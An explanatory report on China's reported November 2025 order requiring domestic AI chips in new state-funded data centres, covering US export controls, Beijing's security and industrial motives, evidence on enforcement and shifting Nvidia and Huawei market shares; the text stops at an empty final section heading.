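# China's November 2025 order to remove foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres

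## What had the United States and China done about AI chips before the order?

In the autumn of 2025, Chinese regulators ordered new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only AI chips from Chinese suppliers, according to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). The sources said projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

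Reuters reported the order on 5 November. By then, the United States had restricted sales of AI chips to China for three years, and China had taken a series of measures against American chips, starting in 2023.

### AI chips and the software that runs on them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train or run AI models. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of multiplications at once. The best-known accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. GPUs were first used for video games. AMD and Intel also sell data-centre chips to China. Chinese suppliers include Huawei, with its Ascend line, and smaller companies such as Cambricon, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame.

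One chip is far too slow to train a large model. If a training run takes roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and a top-end chip sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, the run would take one chip about 800 years. Ten thousand such chips would finish in about a month if they shared the work perfectly. The chips have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip.

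A 2025 Bloomberg investigation of tenders and filings, reported in RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, found that companies hoped to install about 115,000 of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in data centres in western China. US rules barred both chips from China. US officials thought that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had entered the country, and people familiar with the grey market (the resale channels that carry such chips to Chinese buyers) doubted that it could supply 100,000.

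Nvidia's hold on developers also comes from CUDA, the software platform through which programmers use its chips. Nvidia's February 2026 annual report describes software packages for driving, health care and other industries that run on its GPUs and CUDA. A developer who moves to a Huawei chip has to adapt this code to Huawei's own platform, CANN, and then test it for faults. Chinascope's *Chinese Local Governments Target 70+% Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency for AI Data Centers* cites a Financial Times report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had delayed a new model because of malfunctions with Huawei products. A Chinese buyer could therefore prefer Nvidia even where a domestic chip had similar specifications, so officials who wanted domestic chips in data centres could not count on the market to put them there.

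### US export controls, 2022 to 2025

Export controls are US rules that bar the sale of certain goods to certain countries, or require a government licence for it. In August 2022, the US government imposed licensing requirements covering exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, according to the company's quarterly report of May 2026. The Commerce Department announced much broader rules on 7 October, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Officials justified the rules by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons and speed up military decisions.

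The October rules covered chipmaking tools as well as chips. Suppliers needed a licence to equip any Chinese factory making logic chips at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below, and officials would by default refuse one if the factory was Chinese-owned. These equipment controls matter to the order because they limit how many domestic chips there are to buy. Reuters reported in November 2025 that US sanctions on equipment had held back advanced production at SMIC and other leading Chinese manufacturers.

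The 2022 rules tested both a chip's processing power and its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed chips for China that stayed below the interconnect limit, as CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, explains. This was legal, but the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". On 17 October 2023 it announced a new test in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

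The new test dropped interconnect speed and used two other numbers. Total processing performance measures how much arithmetic a chip can do per second. Performance density is that figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and is a rough gauge of how modern the chip is. A data-centre chip needed a full licence if its total performance reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. According to CSET, officials added the second condition because they worried about Chinese companies training large models on greater numbers of weaker chips. The density figure let the Bureau lower the performance limit without also restricting old data-centre chips and gaming cards that it did not mean to control.

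The Bureau also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery, so they could no longer avoid it by buying through foreign subsidiaries. It did not restrict remote access, so a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips in someone else's data centre. CSET expected Chinese companies to feel more pressure to find domestic alternatives.

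Nvidia responded to the 2023 rules with the H20, a weakened chip made for China. It sold well until 9 April 2025, when the US government told the company that exporting it to China would require a licence too. The requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, reviving a measure that officials had discarded in 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that month that it also applied to AMD's MI308. Nvidia expected at the time to write off $5.5 billion, but the final charge, for unsold stock and purchase commitments, was $4.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

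The Trump administration reversed this policy within about three months. In mid-July it agreed to let H20 sales resume, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the news in Beijing. In August it added a condition that Nvidia and AMD give the government 15% of the proceeds from selling certain chips to approved Chinese buyers. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not published a regulation to put this into effect, according to Fortune (2025). That article dates the first licences to July, but Nvidia's filings date them to August. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 revenue under the licences for the quarter that ended on 26 October.

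Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea at the end of October. He told reporters that they had discussed chips, but not Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation, which includes the B200. In an interview recorded after the meeting and broadcast on 2 November (CBS News, *President Donald Trump's extended 60 Minutes interview*, 2025), Trump was asked whether Nvidia could sell its most advanced chips to China. He said no, then added that the Chinese could "deal with NVIDIA", but not for its top products (transcript in Rev, *The Donald Trump 2025 60 Minutes Interview*). He did not say which chips Nvidia could sell.

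Huang had already said at a developer event in late October that Nvidia had not applied for export licences for China, TechInformed reported. He said this was because the Chinese had made it very clear that they did not want the company there for now.

### China's measures over the same years

China's first large step concerned memory chips. On 31 March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, opened a security review of the American manufacturer Micron, and on 21 May it ruled that Micron had failed (Geopolitechs, *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, 2025). Operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, had to stop buying Micron's products. The ruling did not bind other Chinese companies, but they became wary too. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron had decided to leave China's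 server-chip market.

China then set targets for domestic chips, starting at the local level. In March 2024 Shanghai issued guidelines under which domestic computing and storage chips should make up more than 50% of those in the city's AI computing centres by 2025. An unnamed industry adviser told the South China Morning Post that by August 2025 this had become mandatory for data centres across the country, and PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators to source more than…* repeated the report. The claim of a nationwide rule relies on that one person, so it is less well supported than the order itself. Other local targets were higher. Chinascope, summarising an August 2025 Nikkei report, listed 100% self-sufficiency in Beijing by 2027, over 70% in Shanghai by the same year, and about 90% in new AI data centres in Gui'an, a development zone in Guizhou province.

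Chinese officials turned against the H20 just as Washington allowed its sale to China. On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, meaning hidden ways to access or control it from outside, and to hand over supporting documents. Such a summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs pointed out that the CAC had not opened a formal review like the one Micron faced. Over the following weeks the authorities also privately sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices were strongest about government and national-security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

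Then, on 15 September, China's antitrust regulators published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the terms on which they had approved its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. By Nvidia's account, the regulators objected that it had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products to comply with US export controls.

Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly cut electricity bills by up to 50% for large data centres that used domestic chips, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). US controls on chipmaking tools keep Chinese factories on older manufacturing processes, and chips made with those processes generally use more power for the same work, so subsidising electricity makes sense. Huang complained about these subsidies on the day the Reuters story appeared, according to *媒體：中國下令數據中心須採用國產AI晶片* (Deutsche Welle, 2025).

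### Security and industrial motives

Beijing's stated reason for distrusting Nvidia's chips came from US proposals to verify the location of exported chips. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*). Eight House members from both parties introduced their own version on 15 May to combat smuggling into China (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). In July the administration's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location verification.

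In its notice, the CAC justified the summons by citing the lawmakers' call for tracking. It also cited unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, also mentioned the lawmakers. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that some foreign chips might contain back doors and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic ones.

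Nvidia denied the charge immediately, and later in more detail in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. American supporters of the bill also rejected Beijing's reading of it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars anyone from interpreting the law as requiring a kill switch. The CAC's notice did not cite any test of an H20 or describe an actual flaw. When the CAC issued it, the bill had not moved in Congress since its introduction, according to an Associated Press report carried by CTV News.

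Very little evidence therefore supports the accusation against the H20s then on sale. The worry about future chips is harder to dismiss. Nvidia itself warns investors that government-mandated tracking and throttling features could introduce vulnerabilities into its products, and a foreign government would have trouble checking what a later US law had added to the chips. The August notices are also consistent with a security motive, since they were firmest about the most sensitive work.

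The main evidence for an industrial motive, securing buyers for Chinese chipmakers, is the timing and design of China's policies. Shanghai set its target more than a year before the Chip Security Act was introduced. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, also stressed support for domestic AI chips before the bill, at a study session in late April 2025. A 50% quota is an odd defence against back doors, because it allows up to half the chips in a data centre to be foreign. It does guarantee orders to Huawei and its rivals, as does cheap electricity. Those orders might not have come otherwise, given how reluctant developers were to leave CUDA.

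Fear of being cut off could have led to the same measures. Between April and July 2025, the US government stopped H20 sales and then allowed them again, so anyone planning a data centre around Nvidia chips had to consider that it might stop them again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also publicly described the H20 as no longer advanced and argued that selling it would hold back Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reported that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply afterwards.

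As Reuters's sources described it, the order looks more like industrial policy than the August notices did. It applied to any new state-funded data centre, whatever its purpose, and Reuters found that most data centres in China had received state money.

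## What did China order, and was it carried out?

Almost everything known about the order's terms comes from two anonymous people whom Reuters described as familiar with the matter. They said the rule requiring domestic chips covered new projects with any state funding, and that regulators had already spent some weeks giving orders to projects less than 30% complete. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

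The sources said the order covered the H20, which Nvidia could legally sell in China at the time, and the H200 and B200, which it could not. The H200 and B200 were widely available on the grey market, so the order formally barred state-funded projects from using smuggled chips as well as licensed ones.

The order had no reported minimum for state funding, so it would cover a private company with a small grant. One of the two sources said a private technology company had received state funding for a facility in a northwestern province and had planned to use Nvidia chips there, but the project was put on hold before construction began. Reuters named neither the company nor the province, so outsiders cannot check this account. It is the only reported case of the order stopping a particular project.

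Reuters also reviewed government tenders and found that AI data-centre projects had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. This total gives a rough idea of how much the sector relies on public money, but it does not measure what the order affected, because it covers more than four years of funding and Reuters said it was unclear how many projects the guidance covered. In *Doing their own work well*, Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, expected the order to exempt only a small group of private companies that build their own data centres.

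### What the order would do to four projects

Suppose that four data centres were at different stages when the order arrived. All four are invented.

- **10% built, with H20s installed, some state money.** The owner has to take the chips out, even if it bought them legally, and use domestic ones instead. Reuters's sources mentioned no deadline or compensation, and did not say whether the owner could use the chips elsewhere. Such cases may be uncommon, because builders usually install servers after the power and cooling are ready. The likeliest example is a large site built in phases, with one hall already running.
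- **Not yet begun, with H200s on order, some state money.** The owner has to cancel the purchase and redesign the project around domestic chips. The suspended northwestern facility was in roughly this position. Whether the owner gets a deposit back is a matter between it and a grey-market dealer.
- **60% built, some state money.** The reported terms do not settle this case. Officials might let the owner keep its Nvidia chips or make it replace some or all of them, and the sources gave no criteria for the decision.
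- **Any stage, no state money.** The order does not apply. The owner may still face pressure from elsewhere, as the notices about the H20 in August 2025 showed. Reuters later relayed a report by The Information, in *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips*, that regulators had barred TikTok's owner from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. The Information cited two ByteDance employees. If they were right, regulators were giving instructions to individual companies too, and a private company could not assume that it was free to buy Nvidia chips because it had taken no public money.

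A data centre that was already finished and running is a fifth case. Nothing in the Reuters story required its owner to remove anything.

The sources did not explain how officials measured whether a project was 30% complete. If a project's budget is 250 million yuan for the building and 750 million for servers, then when the building is finished but no servers have arrived, the project is 25% complete by spending, and the owner would have to cancel its Nvidia order. If officials go by construction work instead, the same project is far past 30% and gets a case-by-case decision. Because chips make up so much of the cost of an AI data centre, the choice of measure could decide the outcome for many projects.

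The phrase "any state funds" is also ambiguous. It clearly covers a direct grant, but the sources did not say whether it covers cheap land, a tax break or a loan from a state-owned bank. A broad reading would leave very few projects outside the order.

### No official text

The sources did not identify the regulators that issued the order, and said it was unclear whether it applied nationwide or only in certain provinces. Someone who had read a national document would presumably know its scope, so the sources may have seen a local instruction, or heard how officials were applying the policy, without seeing the guidance itself. That is a guess, but it is a reason not to treat the reported wording as if it came from a statute.

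The CAC, the NDRC, Nvidia and AMD did not respond to Reuters's questions, and Intel declined to comment. The order did not come up at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's press conferences on 5 and 7 November, though the story may have appeared too late on 5 November for anyone to ask about it. The ministry would probably have said little anyway, since on both days it referred reporters with questions about particular companies to the "competent authorities". No Chinese agency is known to have published, confirmed or denied the order since then.

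This silence is weak evidence against the story, because the authorities had also sent their August notices about the H20 privately. An unpublished instruction would also be easier to reverse. Trivium China pointed out that because the guidance was not a public regulation, Beijing could let some foreign chips back in if the policy turned out to be premature. It would not have to repeal anything, and outsiders might not notice for some time.

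### How later accounts went further than Reuters

Several organisations repeated the story within days but left out its limits. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, wrote in *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025) that Beijing had ordered all state-funded data centres to stop using or purchasing foreign AI chips, and called the guidance "legislation" and a "law". The brief later acknowledges that the rule did not specify guidelines for China's current data centres, which contradicts its opening. Trivium China's first-day summary, *Beijing bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centers* (2025), also described an order to "stop using" foreign chips. Its weekly recap more carefully limited the order to new projects and those still early in construction.

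Other publications added details that Reuters did not have. eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* (2025) listed the CAC and the NDRC as regulators "believed to be involved", although Reuters had only asked them for comment. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, lists the ban as in force from 5 November 2025. That is the date of the news story on which the entry is based, and Reuters's sources said that regulators had already been giving the orders for weeks. The subtitle of *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that China had banned American GPUs and did not mention state funding.

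Under the order that Reuters described, most state-funded centres still running on Nvidia hardware in 2026 would be complying. They would all be in breach if Beijing had told every state-funded centre to stop using foreign chips.

### Tenders and filings

Showing that a project broke the order requires evidence that it had state money, that it was new or less than 30% complete when the order reached it, that it then installed foreign chips or kept those it had, and that officials had not made an exception. Public documents usually establish one or two of these facts. A tender, for instance, shows what a buyer wanted on a certain date, but not what the buyer received.

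A Reuters review published in December 2025, *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips*, covered more than 100 such documents (tenders and academic papers). Its subject was demand for the H200, which Trump had just agreed to let Nvidia sell to China. Reuters was not trying to test the order, but it gave dates for several purchases and plans, so they can be sorted.

| Buyer or project | Date of document | Nvidia hardware sought | Timing |
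|---|---|---|---|
| Computing centre in Burqin county, Xinjiang | October 2024 | 100 servers with H100s or H200s | Before the order |
| Urumqi Jiangsuan, Xinjiang | 6 June 2025 | More than 8,000 H200s and 12,000 RTX 4090s | Before |
| State-run AI institute, Hefei | June 2025 | 8 H200s | Before |
| Company owned by Binhai county, Jiangsu | July 2025 | 384 H200s | Before, with delivery due by the end of 2025 |
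| Air Force Medical University, Xi'an | August 2025 | 8 H200s | Before |
| Xiaogan Yunqi Data Technology, Hubei | October 2025 | 128 H200 servers | Close to the order, with deployment due by March 2026 |
| Beihang University, Beijing | 8 December 2025 | Rented computing power at H200 level | After |

Only the Beihang tender clearly came after the order, and the university wanted to rent computing power, not buy chips. The order's reported terms do not stop a state university from renting time on someone else's servers. The smaller purchases in the table are also weak evidence of whether the order was carried out, since a laboratory buying one server is not clearly a data-centre project.

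Binhai and Xiaogan are more interesting because their delivery dates fell after the order. The Binhai buyer belonged to the county government, so it almost certainly met the funding test. It wanted 48 servers with eight H200s each. If the project was less than 30% complete in the autumn, the buyer should have cancelled any undelivered chips and removed the rest. If the project was further along, it may have received permission to continue.

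Xiaogan Yunqi planned to spend 307 million yuan on a project for China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company. If its 128 servers also held eight chips each, the project would use 1,024 H200s. However, a project with a state-owned customer does not necessarily receive state funds, and it is unclear whether the October filing came before or after regulators began giving orders. Both deadlines have now passed, but it is not publicly known whether either buyer received its servers. Knowing the answer for Binhai would test the order better than finding many more tenders.

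The reported order would have removed the Nvidia chips from both Xinjiang plans if the projects had state funding and were still at an early stage. Urumqi Jiangsuan wanted 4,500 servers with Huawei's Ascend 910C alongside its Nvidia chips, and the Burqin centre was to have 1,000 servers with domestic chips and 100 with Nvidia's. A rule requiring only some domestic chips would have allowed both plans, and Burqin's would have easily met Shanghai's 50% target, at least by number of servers.

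A year after the order, Reuters examined more than 150 documents and identified projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) built around restricted Nvidia chips (Baptista, 2026, *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects*). The projects were spread from wealthy coastal cities to remote western provinces, and some had local government backing.

This could be widespread disobedience, but the evidence does not establish it. Local-government backing is close to the state funding that the order covered, and the documents show that many Chinese developers kept designing around Nvidia's hardware despite both countries' restrictions. However, the total includes planned projects as well as built ones, and the cost of buildings as well as chips. Reuters could not establish whether the chips had arrived at a site in Gansu, and it did not sort the projects by funding,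 starting date or stage of construction. Some may have had no state money, and others may have passed 30% completion before the order reached them or have since been abandoned.

The 23 billion yuan figure also cannot be used to calculate a rate of non-compliance, because nobody has published the total value of the projects subject to the order. Reuters could count only the projects whose documents it had found. The figure could be too low, because developers who knew about the order had a reason to keep the word "Nvidia" out of public filings. It could also be too high if it includes developers who had quietly dropped their plans, since they had no reason to withdraw their old filings.

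Evidence that a project went without Nvidia chips would be just as hard to interpret. US export controls made the better chips expensive and difficult to get in bulk, so a developer might have switched to Huawei because its dealer could not supply Nvidia chips. Beijing also discouraged purchases in other ways. In May 2026 a Reuters source said that licensed H200 deals had stalled after guidance from Beijing, according to The Standard.

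Two reports from 2026 are weak evidence of whether the order was carried out. In March Deutsche Welle reported that Beihang, the Harbin Institute of Technology and other institutions had recently obtained servers with A100s, which the United States had restricted since 2022. These were university purchases, whereas the reported order was about data-centre projects. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) described a purchase notice dated 17 June for one batch of equipment, including the RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card, and the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work. The centre is a national facility, so its purchases could help test whether the order was followed, but this one cost only 148,500 yuan (a little over $20,000), enough for a few workstations. At most it shows that a state institution could still openly buy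 some Nvidia products seven months after the Reuters story.

One anonymous account describes a project that stopped because of the order, and there is no documented case of a project that clearly violated it. The reviews make it unlikely that Nvidia chips disappeared from Chinese plans. They are consistent with strict enforcement against new state-funded projects, but also with an order that a few provinces applied for a few months.

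### The draft plan with an 80% minimum

In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend around 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them, and the aim was to connect the country's scattered facilities by 2028. Local suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of technology such as AI chips, which could leave room for some foreign chips and so does not fit easily with a total ban.

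The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds. Nearly every new centre in the plan would therefore have state funding, and the order as reported would bar foreign AI chips from it. Yet the 80% minimum would allow up to 20% foreign chips. Beijing may have relaxed the order, or the order may never have been a national rule.

The two policies could also be consistent, depending on what the 80% refers to. If it is an average over the whole network, older centres could account for the foreign share. For example, if half of the network's chips were in existing centres and 40% of those were foreign, and the other half were in new centres with no foreign chips, the network would be 80% domestic. The figure may also cover networking equipment and other hardware, in which case a project could use foreign switches and still have only domestic AI chips.

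It also matters whether officials count chips or computing power. If 20 of every 100 chips are foreign and each does three times as much work as a domestic one, the foreign chips supply 60 units of computing power and the domestic ones 80. A network that is 80% domestic by number then gets about 43% of its computing power from foreign chips. This distinction does not matter under the order, because it excludes all foreign chips.

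A shortage of domestic chips would be a practical reason for some flexibility. In *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, James (2026) doubted that Chinese factories could make enough of them on the reported timetable. Officials have meanwhile been approving more suppliers. Bloomberg reported that nine types of domestic AI chip, including models from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads, had passed a government security review in May, which should make them easier to sell to sensitive sectors.

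Some coverage of the network, like some coverage of the order, claimed more than its sources did. TechRadar gave Udinmwen's *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (2026) an alternative headline that described the network as "all powered by domestically made silicon".

The spending total was also not entirely new. According to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), officials projected in January 2025 that building data infrastructure would bring in roughly 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. That forecast covered total investment, whereas Bloomberg's sources described a programme funded mostly by the state, so the matching figures may not refer to the same money. Only the 80% minimum bears on the order, and it rests on Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

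Those sources said the plan was still in early discussions and details could change. The NDRC and the finance ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. The government is not known to have published a final version by early December 2026, so the 80% figure remains a reported proposal.

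## How have sales of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips changed?

Nvidia said in 2025 that its share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% in 2022 to zero. But the research firm IDC put that share at 34% for the first half of 2026, higher than any Chinese supplier's. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

### What the zero and the 34% count

Jensen Huang repeated the zero figure in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* links his claim to Nvidia's official shipments, which included no new accelerators for Chinese customers in the first half of the year. The figure therefore covers only Nvidia's approved sales of data-centre chips, not the grey market.

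IDC estimates how many accelerator cards reach China from Nvidia, AMD and Chinese suppliers, according to Pan and Chen's Reuters report, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia’s lead shrinks* (2026). In October 2026, Reuters saw IDC's figures for January to June. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in that period, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000.

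Approved sales explain very few of those 678,000. TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reported that Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China in the quarter that ended on 26 July, and that they made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue. That is less than $890 million, or fewer than 45,000 chips if each cost $20,000. Some may have shipped in July, after IDC's period ended.

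The rest probably came through the grey market or were graphics cards that buyers put into servers, like the RTX 4090s that Urumqi Jiangsuan wanted. IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's 34%, or whether it had counted the B200 and the newer B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters story. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) states that IDC's data contain no B200s or B300s, but AdValorem is an investment site and a weaker source.

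### IDC's figures

Nvidia's 678,000 chips were 34% of the market and Huawei's 572,000 were 28%, so the total, allowing for rounding, was between about 2.01 and 2.02 million. AdValorem gives a total of 2.008 million. It also gives an 86% increase in Huawei's shipments, which would put them at about 308,000 a year earlier.

For 2025 as a whole, IDC counted about 4 million cards, 2.2 million of them from Nvidia, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The table compares the two periods. Its 2026 counts for Nvidia and Huawei come directly from IDC, and the others are IDC's percentages multiplied by 2.01 million.

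| Supplier | Cards, all of 2025 | Share | Cards, January to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | 83,000 | 2% | about 60,000 | 3% |
| AMD and all others | about 410,000 | 10% | about 380,000 | 19% |

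Total shipments held steady as Nvidia's fell. Two million cards in six months is the same pace as 4 million in a year, so other suppliers roughly made up for Nvidia's decline. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more cards than they had a year earlier. Huawei's shipments grew by the most cards, but the small suppliers in the last row nearly doubled their combined share.

Card counts are a poor measure of computing power, however. By Nvidia's specifications, an H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and an H20 about 148 trillion. Huawei's Ascend 910C can do roughly 800 trillion. Assuming all of Huawei's 572,000 chips were 910Cs, Nvidia's 678,000 would supply less than a quarter as much computing power as Huawei's if they were all H20s, and almost one and a half times as much if they were all H200s. Without a breakdown by product, IDC's figures are not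 enough to determine which company added more computing power in China in 2026.

Other research firms disagree with IDC, even about past market shares. Bernstein, a brokerage, estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of the market in 2025, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. IDC gave Nvidia 55% and Huawei 20%. Bernstein also forecast that Nvidia's share would fall to about 8% in 2026. By IDC's count, that would be possible only if China bought about 8.5 million accelerators that year, more than twice as many as in 2025, and none of the additional ones came from Nvidia. Bernstein may have left out grey-market chips, which would lower its figure for Nvidia.

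In June, the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers' combined share of China's AI server market would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). It expected Chinese chip companies to have 56%, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to make up the other 23%. By August, Tom's Hardware was reporting that TrendForce forecast a 90% share for Chinese accelerators. All three firms agree that Nvidia is losing ground to Chinese suppliers, but their estimates of its share differ by more than the order could plausibly have changed it.

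### Nvidia's revenue from China

Nvidia's financial reports leave out the grey market but are much firmer than the research firms' estimates.

| Quarter ending | Data-centre chip sales to China |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s before the US licence requirement |
| July 2025 | No H20 sales |
| October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s |
| January 2026 | Nvidia expected almost none |
| April 2026 | Nvidia's forecast assumed none |
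| July 2026 | First H200s, for less than $890 million |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion of Hopper chips |
| January 2027 | Nvidia's forecast assumes none |

The Hopper generation includes the H200. Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang resigned in November 2026, gave the $2.4 billion figure on an earnings call that month, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She also said Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

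The sum was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter, but more than half of what the company had earned from H20s in the quarter to April 2025. The sum covers all Chinese customers, so it does not show how much, if any, came from state-funded projects.

Nvidia's forecasts are a poor guide to its later sales. In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that it was assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China in the following quarter, but it sold the $2.4 billion of chips in that quarter. Nvidia makes the same assumption in its newest forecast, but this time Kress has also said that shipments have stopped.

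### AMD and Intel

Much less is public about AMD's sales. Tom's Hardware reported that AMD shipped about 160,000 accelerators in China in 2025, or 4% of the total counted by IDC. Its MI308, like the H20, has needed a US licence since April 2025.

IDC's published shares for the first half of 2026 omit AMD. The six published shares total 81%, which leaves about 380,000 cards for AMD and the six remaining Chinese companies that IDC tracks, so AMD's sales could have risen or fallen. Neither this remainder nor AMD's 2025 figure separates state-funded buyers from private ones, so the order's effect on AMD is unknown. Nvidia, AMD and the Chinese suppliers make up practically all of IDC's 2025 total, so Intel's accelerator sales in China were negligible.

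### Huawei and the limits on supply

Huawei's chips have become more capable as well as more numerous. Industry analysts told the Associated Press that its newest line, the Ascend 950, was by some measures roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200. Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by linking thousands of them. One of its clusters has 8,192 Ascend 950s, according to Tom's Hardware.

Its smaller rivals are growing quickly from a low base. Cambricon shipped almost as many cards in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. Moore Threads' revenue in the same six months was 1.736 billion yuan ($257 million), up 147% from a year earlier and more than in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Alibaba's T-Head, however, stayed at a 7% share.

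Chinese suppliers might have sold more chips if they could have made more. Rui Ma, founder of the research company Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press in June 2026 that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply. IDC counts shipments, so its figures exclude processors that a supplier has made but cannot yet finish or deliver.

Huawei designs its processors but relies mainly on SMIC to make them. US and allied export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print chip patterns onto silicon wafers. SMIC can print fine patterns with older machines, but only in several passes, each of which takes time and can introduce faults. On a wafer with room for 60 large processors, a drop in the share that work from 80% to 40% would cut the number of working processors from 48 to 24, so the factory would need twice as many wafers for the same output.

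A finished accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Three foreign companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) have long made nearly all of it, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. A supplier with 600,000 working processors but memory for 500,000 can ship only 500,000 accelerators.

TrendForce said that China's most advanced chip factories and its packaging plants, which join processors to memory, were maturing. It expected shipments of high-end Chinese AI chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026.

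Developers' reliance on CUDA also holds Huawei back. It matters most for training the largest models, where one fault can interrupt thousands of chips. The work of running a finished model is easier to divide among small groups of chips. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) makes the same distinction in its headline. Chinese suppliers can therefore win most of the market by number of cards while the leading AI companies still depend on Nvidia for their most demanding work.

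### How much of the change did the order cause?

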